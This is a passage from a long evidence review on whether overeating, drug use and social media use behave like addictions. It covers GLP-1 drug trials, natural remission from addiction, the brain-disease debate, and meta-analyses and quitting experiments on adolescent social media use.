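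### Recordings from one patient's brain

Recordings published in 2025 provided rare direct measurements of activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, during treatment with tirzepatide. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes three people with obesity who still lost control of their eating after weight-loss surgery. They had brain electrodes as part of a deep brain stimulation trial. In two who were not taking tirzepatide, slow electrical activity (7 cycles a second or less) increased when they were severely preoccupied with food.

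The third person was taking tirzepatide. From the second to the fourth month after the implant, this difference was absent and severe preoccupation was rare. The difference and the severe preoccupation both returned between the fifth and seventh months, although the patient was by then on the maximum dose.

The recordings suggest that the activity accompanies food preoccupation, but one patient isn't enough to show that tirzepatide suppressed either. The implant, the researchers' attention or ordinary fluctuation could have produced the quiet months. If the drug did cause the improvement, its effect on this patient wore off.

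### From a shared drug to a shared mechanism

Some people see these results as support for food addiction. Their argument runs:

1. GLP-1 drugs reduce overeating.
2. The same drugs reduce drinking in people with alcohol use disorder.
3. So overeating and problem drinking share a mechanism.
4. So overeating can be an addiction.

GLP-1 drugs clearly reduce eating. They probably also lead people with obesity to drink less alcohol, though there is little evidence for other drinkers. These effects don't prove that eating and drinking share a mechanism, because one drug can work in several ways. Semaglutide, for example, lowers blood sugar partly by acting on the pancreas and reduces appetite largely by acting on the brain.

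Even a shared mechanism would not make overeating an addiction. Beta blockers lower blood pressure and steady nervous musicians' hands by blocking the effects of adrenaline, but stage fright is not a form of high blood pressure. GLP-1 drugs also reduce ordinary hunger, which is not considered an addiction. The same reasoning could equally be used to argue that heavy drinking is partly a form of appetite, since alcohol contains calories.

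Smoking is a better test of a mechanism common to addictions, because cigarettes have no calories and don't fill the stomach. *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a trial in which 255 smokers took either the GLP-1 drug dulaglutide or a placebo, along with standard treatment. After 24 weeks, 43% of the dulaglutide group and 41% of the placebo group were not smoking, and after a year the figure was 32% in both. The smoking results count against a strong effect on all addictions, although the standard treatment included an effective anti-smoking drug, which may have left less room for improvement. In a secondary analysis of the same trial, however, dulaglutide reduced drinking by about 29%.

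Other results are mixed. Semaglutide had no detectable effect on the 31 smokers in the *Lancet* trial, but Hendershot and colleagues found a greater fall in cigarette use among 13 smokers. CU Anschutz also reports fewer days of cannabis use among people taking the tablets. The groups were small, and none of the trials set out mainly to study smoking or cannabis.

### Nausea, fullness and dulled pleasure

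Nausea is unlikely to be the whole explanation for any fall in drinking on GLP-1 drugs. In the *Lancet* trial, 57% of people on semaglutide reported nausea, compared with 7% on placebo, but the nausea was mostly temporary, while the difference in drinking lasted until the end. Exenatide also caused more nausea than placebo without reducing drinking overall. In *Blood phosphatidylethanol measurements indicate GLP-1 receptor stimulation causes delayed decreases*, an analysis of the 30 exenatide trial participants with obesity, a blood marker of drinking differed between the groups only at week 26, long after the stomach symptoms had passed. However, Klausen and colleagues did not measure the severity of nausea well enough to check whether the sickest people drank least.

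Fullness fits Hendershot's results better, since people drank less at a time but no less often. It explains less well why people on pemvidutide had more days without alcohol. A related possibility is that the drugs reduce the desire for calories from any source. In the *Lancet* trial, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Drinking less must have caused some of the weight loss, but not most of it. Compared with the placebo group, the semaglutide group lost 9 kg more and drank about 470 fewer grams of alcohol a month, which at 7 calories a gram would account for only about 2.5 kg over six months.

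The drugs may also slow the absorption of alcohol, because they delay the emptying of the stomach and most alcohol enters the blood from the intestine. A drink would then take effect more gradually and might be less rewarding. The lower breath alcohol readings in Hendershot's trial don't show whether this happens, since people who drink less have lower readings anyway. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same amount of alcohol.

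Finally, the drugs might dull pleasure in general. Manassa Hany, an addiction psychiatrist quoted in HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), suggests that patients may no longer get the same pleasure from alcohol, but they could still enjoy music or friendship as much as before. If the drugs dulled all pleasure, people would probably feel worse, yet in the *Lancet* trial psychological health improved slightly more on semaglutide than on placebo. The smoking results also count against a general effect. Still, a quality-of-life questionnaire could easily miss a modest loss of pleasure.

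### Appetite and willpower

The eating trials support one part of the exploitation view. People on tirzepatide ate far less, even though they lived among the same foods and made no greater effort to restrain themselves. This makes it hard to blame overeating mainly on weak character, since how much people eat depends a great deal on how strongly they want to eat.

GLP-1 drugs can reduce the desire for food without revealing its cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache without revealing what caused it. Their effect therefore does not show that food companies created the desire. The drugs reduce appetite in general, so they would probably have reduced eating on Hall's unprocessed diet too. The results also suggest that "overpower" is too strong a word, at least for many people. If a hormone signal can make the same snack easy to refuse, the snack's appeal depends on the eater's state as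 well as the recipe.

When people stop taking semaglutide or tirzepatide, their appetite usually returns and they regain much of the weight. This is partly because the body responds to weight loss by increasing hunger, which would happen to some extent whatever food was on sale. An exploitation theorist can therefore attribute at most part of the regain to the products' renewed effect on appetite.

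Much less is known about what happens to drinking after treatment ends. The *Lancet* trial collected no drinking data after week 26. In the exenatide trial, 55 people came back six months after treatment ended. The two groups drank similar amounts, though the former exenatide group scored worse on a questionnaire about alcohol problems. Because exenatide had not reduced drinking overall, the follow-up provides little evidence about relapse. A problem that returns when treatment stops is also not necessarily an addiction, since blood pressure rises again when patients stop taking their pills.

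## Recovery without treatment, and whether addiction is a disease or a choice

Most people who become addicted to a drug eventually stop meeting the criteria for addiction, usually without professional help. Some researchers see this remission as evidence that addiction is a kind of choice, while others say addiction is a brain disease from which many people recover. The dispute also matters for food, games and phones, because a harmful habit does less damage if most people can correct it themselves.

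### Heroin in Vietnam

Two US congressmen returned from Vietnam in 1971 and claimed that 10–15% of American servicemen were addicted to heroin, according to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016). President Nixon worried about what would happen when they came home. His drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the army test departing soldiers' urine and delay those who tested positive for two weeks of detoxification. Jaffe also asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them.

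Robins's team took a random sample of 450 returning enlisted men and another 450 who had tested positive. They interviewed 95% of the men 8–12 months after their return and checked their answers against army records and new urine samples. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After coming home, 10% used heroin, but just under 1% became addicted again, about one for every 20 who had been dependent in Vietnam. Over three years, 5% of the men were addicted at some point. By comparison, more than 90% of people treated for heroin addiction in the United States relapsed within a year.

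Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to find at home. Their reasons for avoiding it included fear of addiction, illness and arrest, and the disapproval of friends and family. It was also much less attractive than in Vietnam, where $6 a day bought heroin about 90% pure. In the United States, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, and injecting was the most efficient way to use it.

The study shows that a change of surroundings can end a heroin habit, but the men were not typical heroin addicts. Most had smoked the drug for less than a year, and few had used it daily. Withdrawal symptoms alone don't show addiction, so fewer than 20% may have been addicted. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. Some men also seem to have replaced heroin with alcohol. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had serious drinking problems,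 which were especially common among those who had used heroin in Vietnam.

### Remission in national surveys

The best-known estimates of remission in the general population come from Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine*. They used a US survey in which about 43,000 adults reported when any dependence had started and stopped.

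| Drug | Estimated lifetime remission | Time until half had remitted |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 91% | 14 years |
| Cannabis | 97% | 6 years |
| Cocaine | 99% | 5 years |

The psychologist Gene Heyman fitted curves to these data. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, puts the time to half remission at 4 years for cocaine, 6 for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. He found that a roughly constant proportion of the people still dependent remitted each year, as in radioactive decay:

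share still dependent after t years = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

About 16% of those still dependent remit each year if the half-life is 4 years, and about 4% if it is 16 years. Heyman concludes that the changes drugs cause in the brain don't make quitting any less likely as the years pass. But people who stay addicted are more likely to die before anyone can interview them. Their absence would raise the apparent remission rate, especially after many years of dependence, and could hide a real decline in the chance of quitting.

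Being in remission in these surveys also doesn't mean a person is free of problems. Someone can stop meeting the criteria while still drinking heavily, which is why Dawson, Grant and colleagues (2006), in *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence*, list "asymptomatic risk drinking" as a separate outcome. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that 72% of Canadians with a history of cannabis dependence were in remission, but only 53% were free of all the mental illnesses, addictions and suicidal thoughts in the survey, compared with 92% of people with no history of cannabis dependence.

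The remission rate depends heavily on who counts as addicted. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* compares two sets of criteria in another US survey. Under the standard criteria, 24.9% of people had had an alcohol disorder at some time and 9.9% had one in the past year, so 60% of those ever affected had remitted. Under stricter criteria based on Wakefield's idea of harmful dysfunction, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%, so only 37% had remitted. In the Swedish Lundby study, 39% of a group of men with alcoholism remitted over 40 years, according to *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort*.

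Some apparent remission is probably measurement error. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had *ever* been dependent on alcohol. A history of dependence can't go away, so everyone who met the criteria the first time should have met them again. About 90% of women and 95% of men from treatment centers did, but only 30% of women and 65% of men from the community. Many mild cases in surveys may therefore never have been addictions. Forgetting can also make remission look rarer than it is, because surveys miss people who recovered long ago and no longer remember their symptoms.

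### The people whom surveys and clinics miss

Surveys can overstate recovery because they miss people who have died. Suppose 100 people become addicted. Thirty years later, 45 have recovered, 15 are still addicted and 40 have died of their addiction. A survey of the living would find that 75% had recovered, though only 45% of the original group had. Heyman thinks too few addicted people are dead or missing to change the trends much. That is plausible for cannabis but not for opioids, which Lopez-Quintero and colleagues did not include. Heilig and colleagues report that people with opioid addiction die at about 15 times the rate of the general population, and that fewer than 30% of the survivors are stably abstinent after 10–30 years.

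Outcomes look better when measured at a single point in time. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* describes a group of Californians whom the state committed to treatment in the early 1960s. Thirty-three years later, 56% of the survivors gave urine samples with no opioids, but the test detects only use in the past few days. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports on an Australian group followed for 18–20 years. The share using heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4%, but nearly all of the drop came in the first 11 years.

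Clinical samples are misleading in the opposite direction. If half of all addictions lasted one year and half lasted 19, then 95% of the people addicted on any given day would have the long kind, and a doctor would mostly meet patients who go years without recovering. According to Heyman, until the mid-1970s nearly all studies of addiction used people who had been in treatment, often in prison hospitals. Many of them were poor, unmarried and had long arrest records, all of which are now known to predict continued use. The belief that addiction is nearly always chronic came largely from studies of such patients.

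### How long behavioral addictions last

Behavioral problems seem to end even sooner, at least when people diagnose themselves. Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues (2015), in *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, used five yearly surveys of 4,121 adults in Ontario, Canada. Each survey asked whether over-involvement in certain activities had caused significant problems in the past 12 months.

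| Activity | People who ever reported a problem | In one survey only | In every survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 308 | 83% | 0% |
| Video gaming | 201 | 76% | 0% |
| Online chat | 144 | 74% | 1% |
| Sex or pornography | 235 | 68% | 4% |
| Shopping | 425 | 64% | 3% |
| Eating (four surveys) | 600 | 58% | 6% |

Few people sought help, except for problems with eating or exercise. On average, about one in ten people with gaming, shopping or sexual problems had ever done so. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues conclude that most people recovered without help, and that this is hard to reconcile with the view that addictions get worse unless treated.

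Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. One yes-or-no question can't distinguish an addiction from a short-lived problem. People who reported a problem averaged only about three or four points on a 21-item symptom scale when they first did so. Anyone who first reported a problem in the last survey could report it only once, however long it lasted afterward. Answering "yes" also brought up many extra questions, which may have taught people to answer "no" the next year. The participants were 46 on average, so the results may not apply to teenagers.

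Studies that use gaming criteria find more persistence. *Mental health predictors of Internet gaming disorder* reports that 35.8% of cases among university students persisted over three years of follow-up. It also cites two studies of younger students, in South Korea and Shanghai, that found 39.4% and 41.7%, and a meta-analysis of nine studies that estimated 50%, with individual results from 24% to 84%. *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* cites an even wider range, with 84% stability after two years in one study and less than 1% in another. Results that far apart suggest that the researchers were measuring different things.

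There is much less evidence on social media. In *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Evaluation of the Social Network Use Disorder*, 307 people answered questions about their symptoms twice, two to three years apart. The correlation between the two symptom counts was 0.29 for social networks and 0.36 for gaming, so people's first scores only weakly predicted their second.

### The brain-disease model

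Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease. Nora Volkow, George Koob and Thomas McLellan defended the idea in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016. In their account, repeated drug use dulls the brain's response to ordinary rewards, strengthens its reactions to stress and drug cues, and weakens the regions that restrain impulses. A person may then keep taking a drug despite wanting to stop. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes a disease-model definition that refers to "a substantial loss of self-control, as indicated by compulsive drug taking".

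Heilig and colleagues updated the model in response to critics. They accept that many people recover without treatment, and they no longer define addiction as chronic and relapsing. They use the word "addiction" only for the severe end of substance use disorder, though they admit that nobody knows exactly where it begins. No brain scan can diagnose addiction, but they point out that the same is true of schizophrenia and migraine.

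Heilig and colleagues also accept that addicted people have some choice. In their view, a person with the disease can choose well most of the time but is still more likely than others to make a disastrous choice. About half of the variation in people's risk of alcohol addiction is genetic. Heyman answers that political and religious beliefs are partly heritable too. Heilig and colleagues reply that normal anatomy also shapes healthy organs, yet abnormal anatomy can still cause disease.

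They ask where choices come from, if not from the brain. This argument is too broad, because the decision to take up chess also comes from the brain. Their better question is whether addictive behavior is mostly a healthy brain's response to bad circumstances, or whether something has gone wrong that leads to bad choices even in normal circumstances. Answering that would require evidence that particular brain changes cause people to keep using drugs. Animal experiments provide some, but most human imaging studies compare addicted people with others at a single point in time.

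They also argue that the disease label is justified because it helps people get treatment. *Real-world effectiveness of medication-assisted treatment and psychotherapy for opioid use disorder* found that medication was associated with a remission rate about 2.3 times as high as with no treatment, though this result comes from health records, not a trial. If the label helps people get treatment, insurers have a good reason to accept it, but that isn't evidence about what causes addiction.

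### How good choices can add up to a bad life

Heyman thinks people addicted to drugs respond to benefits and drawbacks as others do, but compare their options over too short a period. His model explains how a person could choose the better option for each day and still end up worse off. Suppose a drug day is always more enjoyable than an ordinary day, but each drug day makes later days of both kinds worse through tolerance, debt and quarrels. The values below are invented.

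| Drug days in the last ten | Value of a drug day | Value of an ordinary day | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In every row, the drug is the better choice for today. But someone who always picks the option that is currently better, a habit psychologists call "melioration", moves down the table and ends up with an average of 4, half of what a person who never takes the drug gets. Heyman calls this result a local optimum and the drug-free life a global one. Quitting is hard because the first ordinary day is worth 0, compared with 4 for another drug day, and ordinary days recover their value only after a period of abstinence.

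He also cites hyperbolic discounting, a common pattern in how people and animals value delayed rewards:

present value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose that k is 1 per day and that, before discounting, a drink tonight is worth 10 and a clear head tomorrow is worth 15. Tonight, the drink is still worth 10 but the clear head only 7.5, so the person drinks. Ten days earlier, the drink was worth 0.91 and the clear head 1.25, so the person sincerely planned not to drink. This reversal produces the failed resolutions that count as a symptom of addiction, without any damage to the brain.

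In support of his model, Heyman notes that people often say they quit because of their children, their money or fear of arrest. These are ordinary reasons for a decision, and he thinks they have little to do with recovery from diseases such as diabetes. He draws that contrast too sharply, because money and family also affect whether people with diabetes take their medicine, which was part of McLellan's case for treating addiction as a disease. Heyman has also found that current and former heavy drug users are more prone to melioration than other people. This fits his theory, but a defender of the disease model could say that this tendency is what has gone wrong in them.

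### Positions in between

In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) accepts that addiction may always involve some brain dysfunction, but argues that the dysfunction seriously impairs people only in certain surroundings. He concludes that addiction is often a disease, but not one located wholly in the brain. The Vietnam veterans are a good example, because many recovered after moving to a different setting.

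Hanna Pickard, another philosopher, argues in *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012) that people often continue using drugs because drugs relieve misery and they have few other ways to relieve it. She thinks they keep some control, though exercising it may be very hard, and that clinicians should hold them responsible without blaming them. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014) similarly say in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* that people use drugs for reasons, while accepting that medication has a place in treatment. Pickard's account explains why someone might relapse after withdrawal symptoms have gone, since the misery may remain. It fits less well with people who had a good life before they began using.

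### Paying people to stop

In contingency management, a clinic pays patients for evidence that they have not used a drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested this with 40 cocaine-dependent adults in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994). Everyone received counseling, and half also received vouchers for the first 12 weeks. The first cocaine-free urine sample earned $2.50, and each consecutive one after that earned $1.25 more than the one before. Every three in a row also earned a $10 bonus. A positive sample reset the payment to $2.50. Patients gave three samples a week, so one who stayed off cocaine for all 12 weeks could earn $997.50.

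After 24 weeks, 75% of the voucher group were still in treatment, compared with 40% of the others. They averaged 11.7 consecutive weeks off cocaine, against 6.0 for the others. Later trials found the same short-term benefit with other drugs. The benefit shrinks once the payments stop, although a 2021 meta-analysis by Ginley and colleagues found that the odds of abstinence were still 22% higher about six months later.

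The contingency management results refute the idea that addicted people literally cannot stop, because vouchers can get them to stop but could not stop an epileptic seizure. The results also support Heyman's claim that better alternatives change behavior. Similarly, most rats will give up cocaine for a sweet drink. But Heilig and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that addiction changes the odds. They also cite a 1940 experiment in which chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine but chose morphine when in withdrawal, so the value of an alternative depends partly on the state of the body. The contingency management results therefore count against the strong version of the disease model but don't show whether Heyman's model or the revised disease model is right.

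### What remission says about correcting a habit

High remission rates show that most people who develop a drug problem don't permanently lose the ability to change. They don't show that people change by willpower alone, because their circumstances may also have changed. Many of the Vietnam veterans moved away from cheap heroin, and other people find a job or a partner. The rates also don't show that people who are still addicted could stop if they tried as hard as those who recovered, because the two groups may differ in severity, income or mental health.

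A problem can also do great harm even if everyone recovers from it. If 1% of a population becomes addicted each year and the average addiction lasts five years, about 5% will be addicted at any time. Half of nicotine addictions last more than 26 years, which is long enough to cause fatal lung disease.

People take longest to recover from nicotine, although most smokers know it is dangerous. Heyman's model suggests this is because smoking does little immediate damage to work or family life. Cocaine is illegal and expensive, and it causes trouble sooner. Like cigarettes, snacks and social media are legal, cheap and always within reach, and any harm builds up slowly. People might therefore be slow to correct these habits even if they are able to. In most of the gaming studies, at least half of the cases ended within a few years, which is some reason for optimism, but nobody has followed heavy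 users of snacks or social media for long enough to know whether their habits end as quickly.

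## How large the average effects of screens and social media are

Few teenagers meet strict criteria for addiction to social media, but the apps could still make millions of others slightly unhappier. Most researchers now accept that heavier users are a little unhappier on average. They disagree about whether the apps cause this and whether a difference this small matters.

### The 2019 estimate

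In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski estimated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. They used two American surveys and one British survey, with 355,358 participants in total, most aged 12 to 18.

They wanted to solve a problem with large surveys. These surveys ask dozens of questions about mood and several about screens, so a researcher can combine the answers in many ways, and with so many participants almost any combination gives a statistically significant result. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter on the same work, describes how the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues had earlier analyzed one American survey. Their analytical choices gave a more negative result for social media than 88% of the alternatives.

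Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which means running every analysis that a reasonable researcher might have chosen and reporting all the results. The British survey had 24 suitable questions for teenagers and 25 for their parents. A researcher could average any selection of questions from one list, measure technology use in six ways, and either include control variables or leave them out. The number of possible analyses was therefore

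(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

They ran 20,004 of these, along with 40,966 analyses of one American survey and 372 of the other. The table gives the median results as standardized coefficients. These are similar to correlations, except that some of the analyses hold other variables constant. A negative number means heavier users had lower well-being.

| Survey | All analyses | Social media only | Without controls | With controls |
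|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | −0.035 | Not asked separately | −0.035 | −0.034 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | −0.005 | −0.031 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | −0.032 | −0.056 | −0.068 | −0.005 |

In the best-known comparison, from one American survey, eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative link with well-being as technology use did. Being bullied had a negative link more than four times as strong as that of technology use. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link than technology use did.

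The comparison with potatoes shows that a link this small can easily arise without either thing causing the other, though a real effect of the same size could still be important. In the other American survey, listening to music was linked to low well-being about 33 times as strongly as technology use was, probably in part because unhappy teenagers listen to more music.

### Girls, social media and the choice of controls

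Twenge and Haidt thought the 2019 analysis had hidden the harm of social media by averaging its effects with those of harmless activities. The analysis counted television and owning a computer as "technology". In *Social Media Is Riskier for Kids Than ‘Screen Time’*, Haidt, Twenge and Cummins compare this to judging the safety of candy from studies of "sweets" that include fresh fruit and carrots. They accept that screen time in general is only weakly linked to poor mental health.

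Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) published their objections, *Underestimating digital media harm*, in the same journal as the original paper. Orben and Przybylski replied, with further analyses, that their analytical choices had not produced the small associations. Twenge, Haidt and others later reran the specification curves on the same surveys, but separated social media from other screens and girls from boys, removed some of the controls, and gave each well-being scale equal weight. Among girls, the median links between social media use and mental health ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, or about 1% to 6% of the variance. Twenge writes in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that a Spanish group also criticized the 2019 paper for averaging across technologies.

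Separating girls and social media is reasonable, because the main public worry was about girls on social media. The choice of controls is harder to settle. The British controls included closeness to parents and dislike of school. If social media makes a girl dislike school, and disliking school makes her unhappy, then dislike of school is a mediator, a step by which the harm occurs. Suppose the total link is made up like this:

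−0.05 directly + (0.25 × −0.20) through dislike of school = −0.10

An analysis that controls for dislike of school will give only −0.05 and leave out half of the harm. But if girls who already dislike school go online to escape it, dislike of school is a confounder, a separate cause of both heavy use and unhappiness. In that case −0.05 is correct and −0.10 is double the true effect. A cross-sectional survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. In *Social media and youth mental health* (2024), Parry and his co-authors used simulations to show how ignoring confounders can bias conclusions. They want researchers to state their causal assumptions precisely before analyzing the data.

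### What later reviews have found

The largest recent review of longitudinal studies, by Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, pooled 153 studies and found that social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12). The correlation was 0.14 for substance use, 0.11 for self-injurious thoughts and behavior, and −0.07 for academic achievement. Video games had a correlation of 0.16 with aggression, but also 0.10 with better attention and mental control.

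The abstract gives a range of 0.09 to 0.21 for the harms linked to social media. The top of that range is for problematic internet use, so it mostly shows that heavy social media users tend to have trouble controlling their internet use. The estimate for depression is at the bottom of the range.

Only about 21% of the results accounted for how the children were doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a child who was already depressed, used social media heavily and stayed depressed would strengthen the correlation. The link with depression was also weaker over longer periods, falling from 0.12 for follow-ups of up to a year to 0.03 for those of more than three years. If harm built up steadily, the link should have grown. Teague told Dolan that the review can't prove causation and that struggling children may use social media differently (*Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social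 media to poorer youth mental health*, 2026).

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*, writes that where researchers find associations over time between social media use and mental health, these mainly suggest that young people with existing problems use the platforms more often or in different ways (Odgers, 2024). *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, disputes this. Both could be right, since an unhappy teenager might spend more time online and feel worse as a result.

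The skeptics' estimate is not far from Teague's. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis by Stetson University psychologist Christopher Ferguson and his colleagues, which covered 46 studies.

| Review | Who and what | Association with social media use |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's group | Time spent and mental health problems in adolescents | 0.061 |
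| Teague and colleagues | Use and depression over time | 0.09 |
| Fassi's group, patients | Time spent and symptoms such as anxiety and low mood | 0.08 |
| Fassi's group, general population | Time spent and symptoms such as anxiety and low mood | 0.12 |

Ferguson's group had decided that an association below 0.10 was too small to matter in practice, and they put "no evidence" of a correlation in their title. Teague and colleagues describe their associations as "modest but consistent" and comparable to those for physical inactivity or a poor diet. The difference between 0.06 and 0.09 is too small to explain such different conclusions, so the two groups disagree mostly about what size of association deserves attention.

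The figures for patients come from a 2024 review by Fassi and colleagues, described in The Mental Elf's *Critical lack of evidence about social media use and youth mental health in clinical populations*. The link was no stronger among patients, although they might be expected to be more vulnerable. However, only 11% of the results came from patients, and the estimate for time spent on social media rests on seven studies with 2,893 people. Nearly all patients also have fairly severe symptoms, and correlations tend to shrink when people's symptoms vary less. So the result doesn't show that social media is as safe for a depressed teenager as for anyone else.

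### The Australian cohort and the problem of small studies

In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) report the link in cases per 100 people, which makes its size easier to judge. They surveyed 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year. High depressive symptoms were more common a year later among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one, by 6.3 per 100 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The difference was largest for girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100, though the confidence interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9).

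If the link were entirely causal, there would be one extra case for about every 16 teenagers in the heavier group. This is roughly consistent with a correlation of 0.09, although it sounds worse. If 20% of light users had high symptoms, for example, a rise to 26.3% would correspond to a standardized difference of about 0.2. The study relies on the teenagers' own reports of their use and mood.

Small studies of such a weak link will often disagree by chance. *Social media use and adolescent mental health* (2026), an umbrella review of 72 earlier reviews, examines statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. A study needs about 970 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, but only about 85 for a correlation of 0.30.

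The typical study had more than 80% power in only four of 15 meta-analyses of general social media use. Studies of problematic use had far more power because the link was stronger. Low power can explain why the findings are mixed, but it doesn't show that the effects that some studies didn't find are real. The power calculations used effect sizes from the meta-analyses, so if confounding inflated those effect sizes, it also inflated the calculated power. Larger samples would not remove the confounding.

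### Errors in reported screen time

Most of these studies ask teenagers how long they spend online, and people are bad at estimating this. Haidt, Rausch and Twenge, in *Social Media and Mental Health*, argue that the true links are therefore larger than the measured ones, "perhaps by a lot". The standard formula supports them if the errors are random:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of time measure × reliability of mood measure)

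Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. In an earlier meta-analysis, Parry and others found a correlation of about 0.38 between the use people reported and the use their devices logged. If the logs are accurate, the reliability of reported time is about 0.38², or 0.14. With a reliability of 0.8 for mood, the measured correlation would be about a third of the true one, so a measured correlation of 0.09 would imply a true one of about 0.26.

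But the errors are probably not random. An unhappy teenager may feel that she wastes her life on her phone, and so report more hours than a happy one with the same habits. This would create a correlation even if time online had no effect on mood. In the British survey, the median association between technology use and well-being was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being, but almost zero when their parents rated it. In *Discussion*, another thesis chapter, Orben also found the most negative correlations when adolescents estimated their past use from memory.

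These comparisons suggest that measurement error can inflate the links, but not that it always does. Parents often don't notice a teenager's misery, and Teague and colleagues found that the link with one outcome, positive development, was stronger in studies that logged use on devices. Better measurement could therefore raise or lower the estimates.

### Experiments in quitting

Random assignment deals with confounding, and errors in reported time matter less because the researchers know who was asked to stop. The largest experiments come from a group that includes the Stanford economist Hunt Allcott. In the group's first, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), he and three co-authors studied about 1,700 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The well-being of those paid to deactivate improved by about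 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone.

A much larger experiment repeated the test before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. On the distress scale used earlier, which has a standard deviation of 10 points, each change would be about half a point. According to Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026), the researchers equate the improvement to about 3.8% more people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

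Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The control groups also deactivated their accounts for the first of the six weeks, so the experiment measures the benefit of the extra five weeks. Women under 25 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, which fits Haidt's account, but this was an exploratory result.

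Two trials with broader restrictions found much larger effects. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, though they could still call, text and use a computer. Their mental health improved by about half a standard deviation. In Denmark, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) studied 89 families with 181 children and adolescents. Half the families handed in their smartphones and cut leisure screen time to three hours a week per person.

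| People | Restriction | Length | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 adults (2018) | No Facebook | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Adult Facebook users (2020) | No Facebook | 6 weeks | 0.060 |
| Adult Instagram users (2020) | No Instagram | 6 weeks | 0.041 |
| 467 adults | No internet on the phone | 2 weeks | About 0.5 |
| 181 Danish children and adolescents | Three hours of leisure screen time a week | 2 weeks | 0.53 |

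The larger effects of broader restrictions make sense, since giving up one app may achieve little if people move to another. Participants' expectations could also explain part of the difference. In the mobile internet trial, only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, which would normally reduce any benefit. In the Danish trial, parents rated their children's behavior and knew which group they were in.

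Neither trial isolates the effect of social media on teenagers, and few others do. In one Canadian trial, 220 students aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or used it as usual. Those who cut down reported less anxiety and depression. But the result may not apply to people without such symptoms, and many of the participants were adults.

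### Should researchers pool the experiments?

Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and found that using it less had an average benefit of d = 0.088, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the experiments do not support the claim that social media harms mental health. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that he had combined studies that should be kept apart and miscoded some of them.

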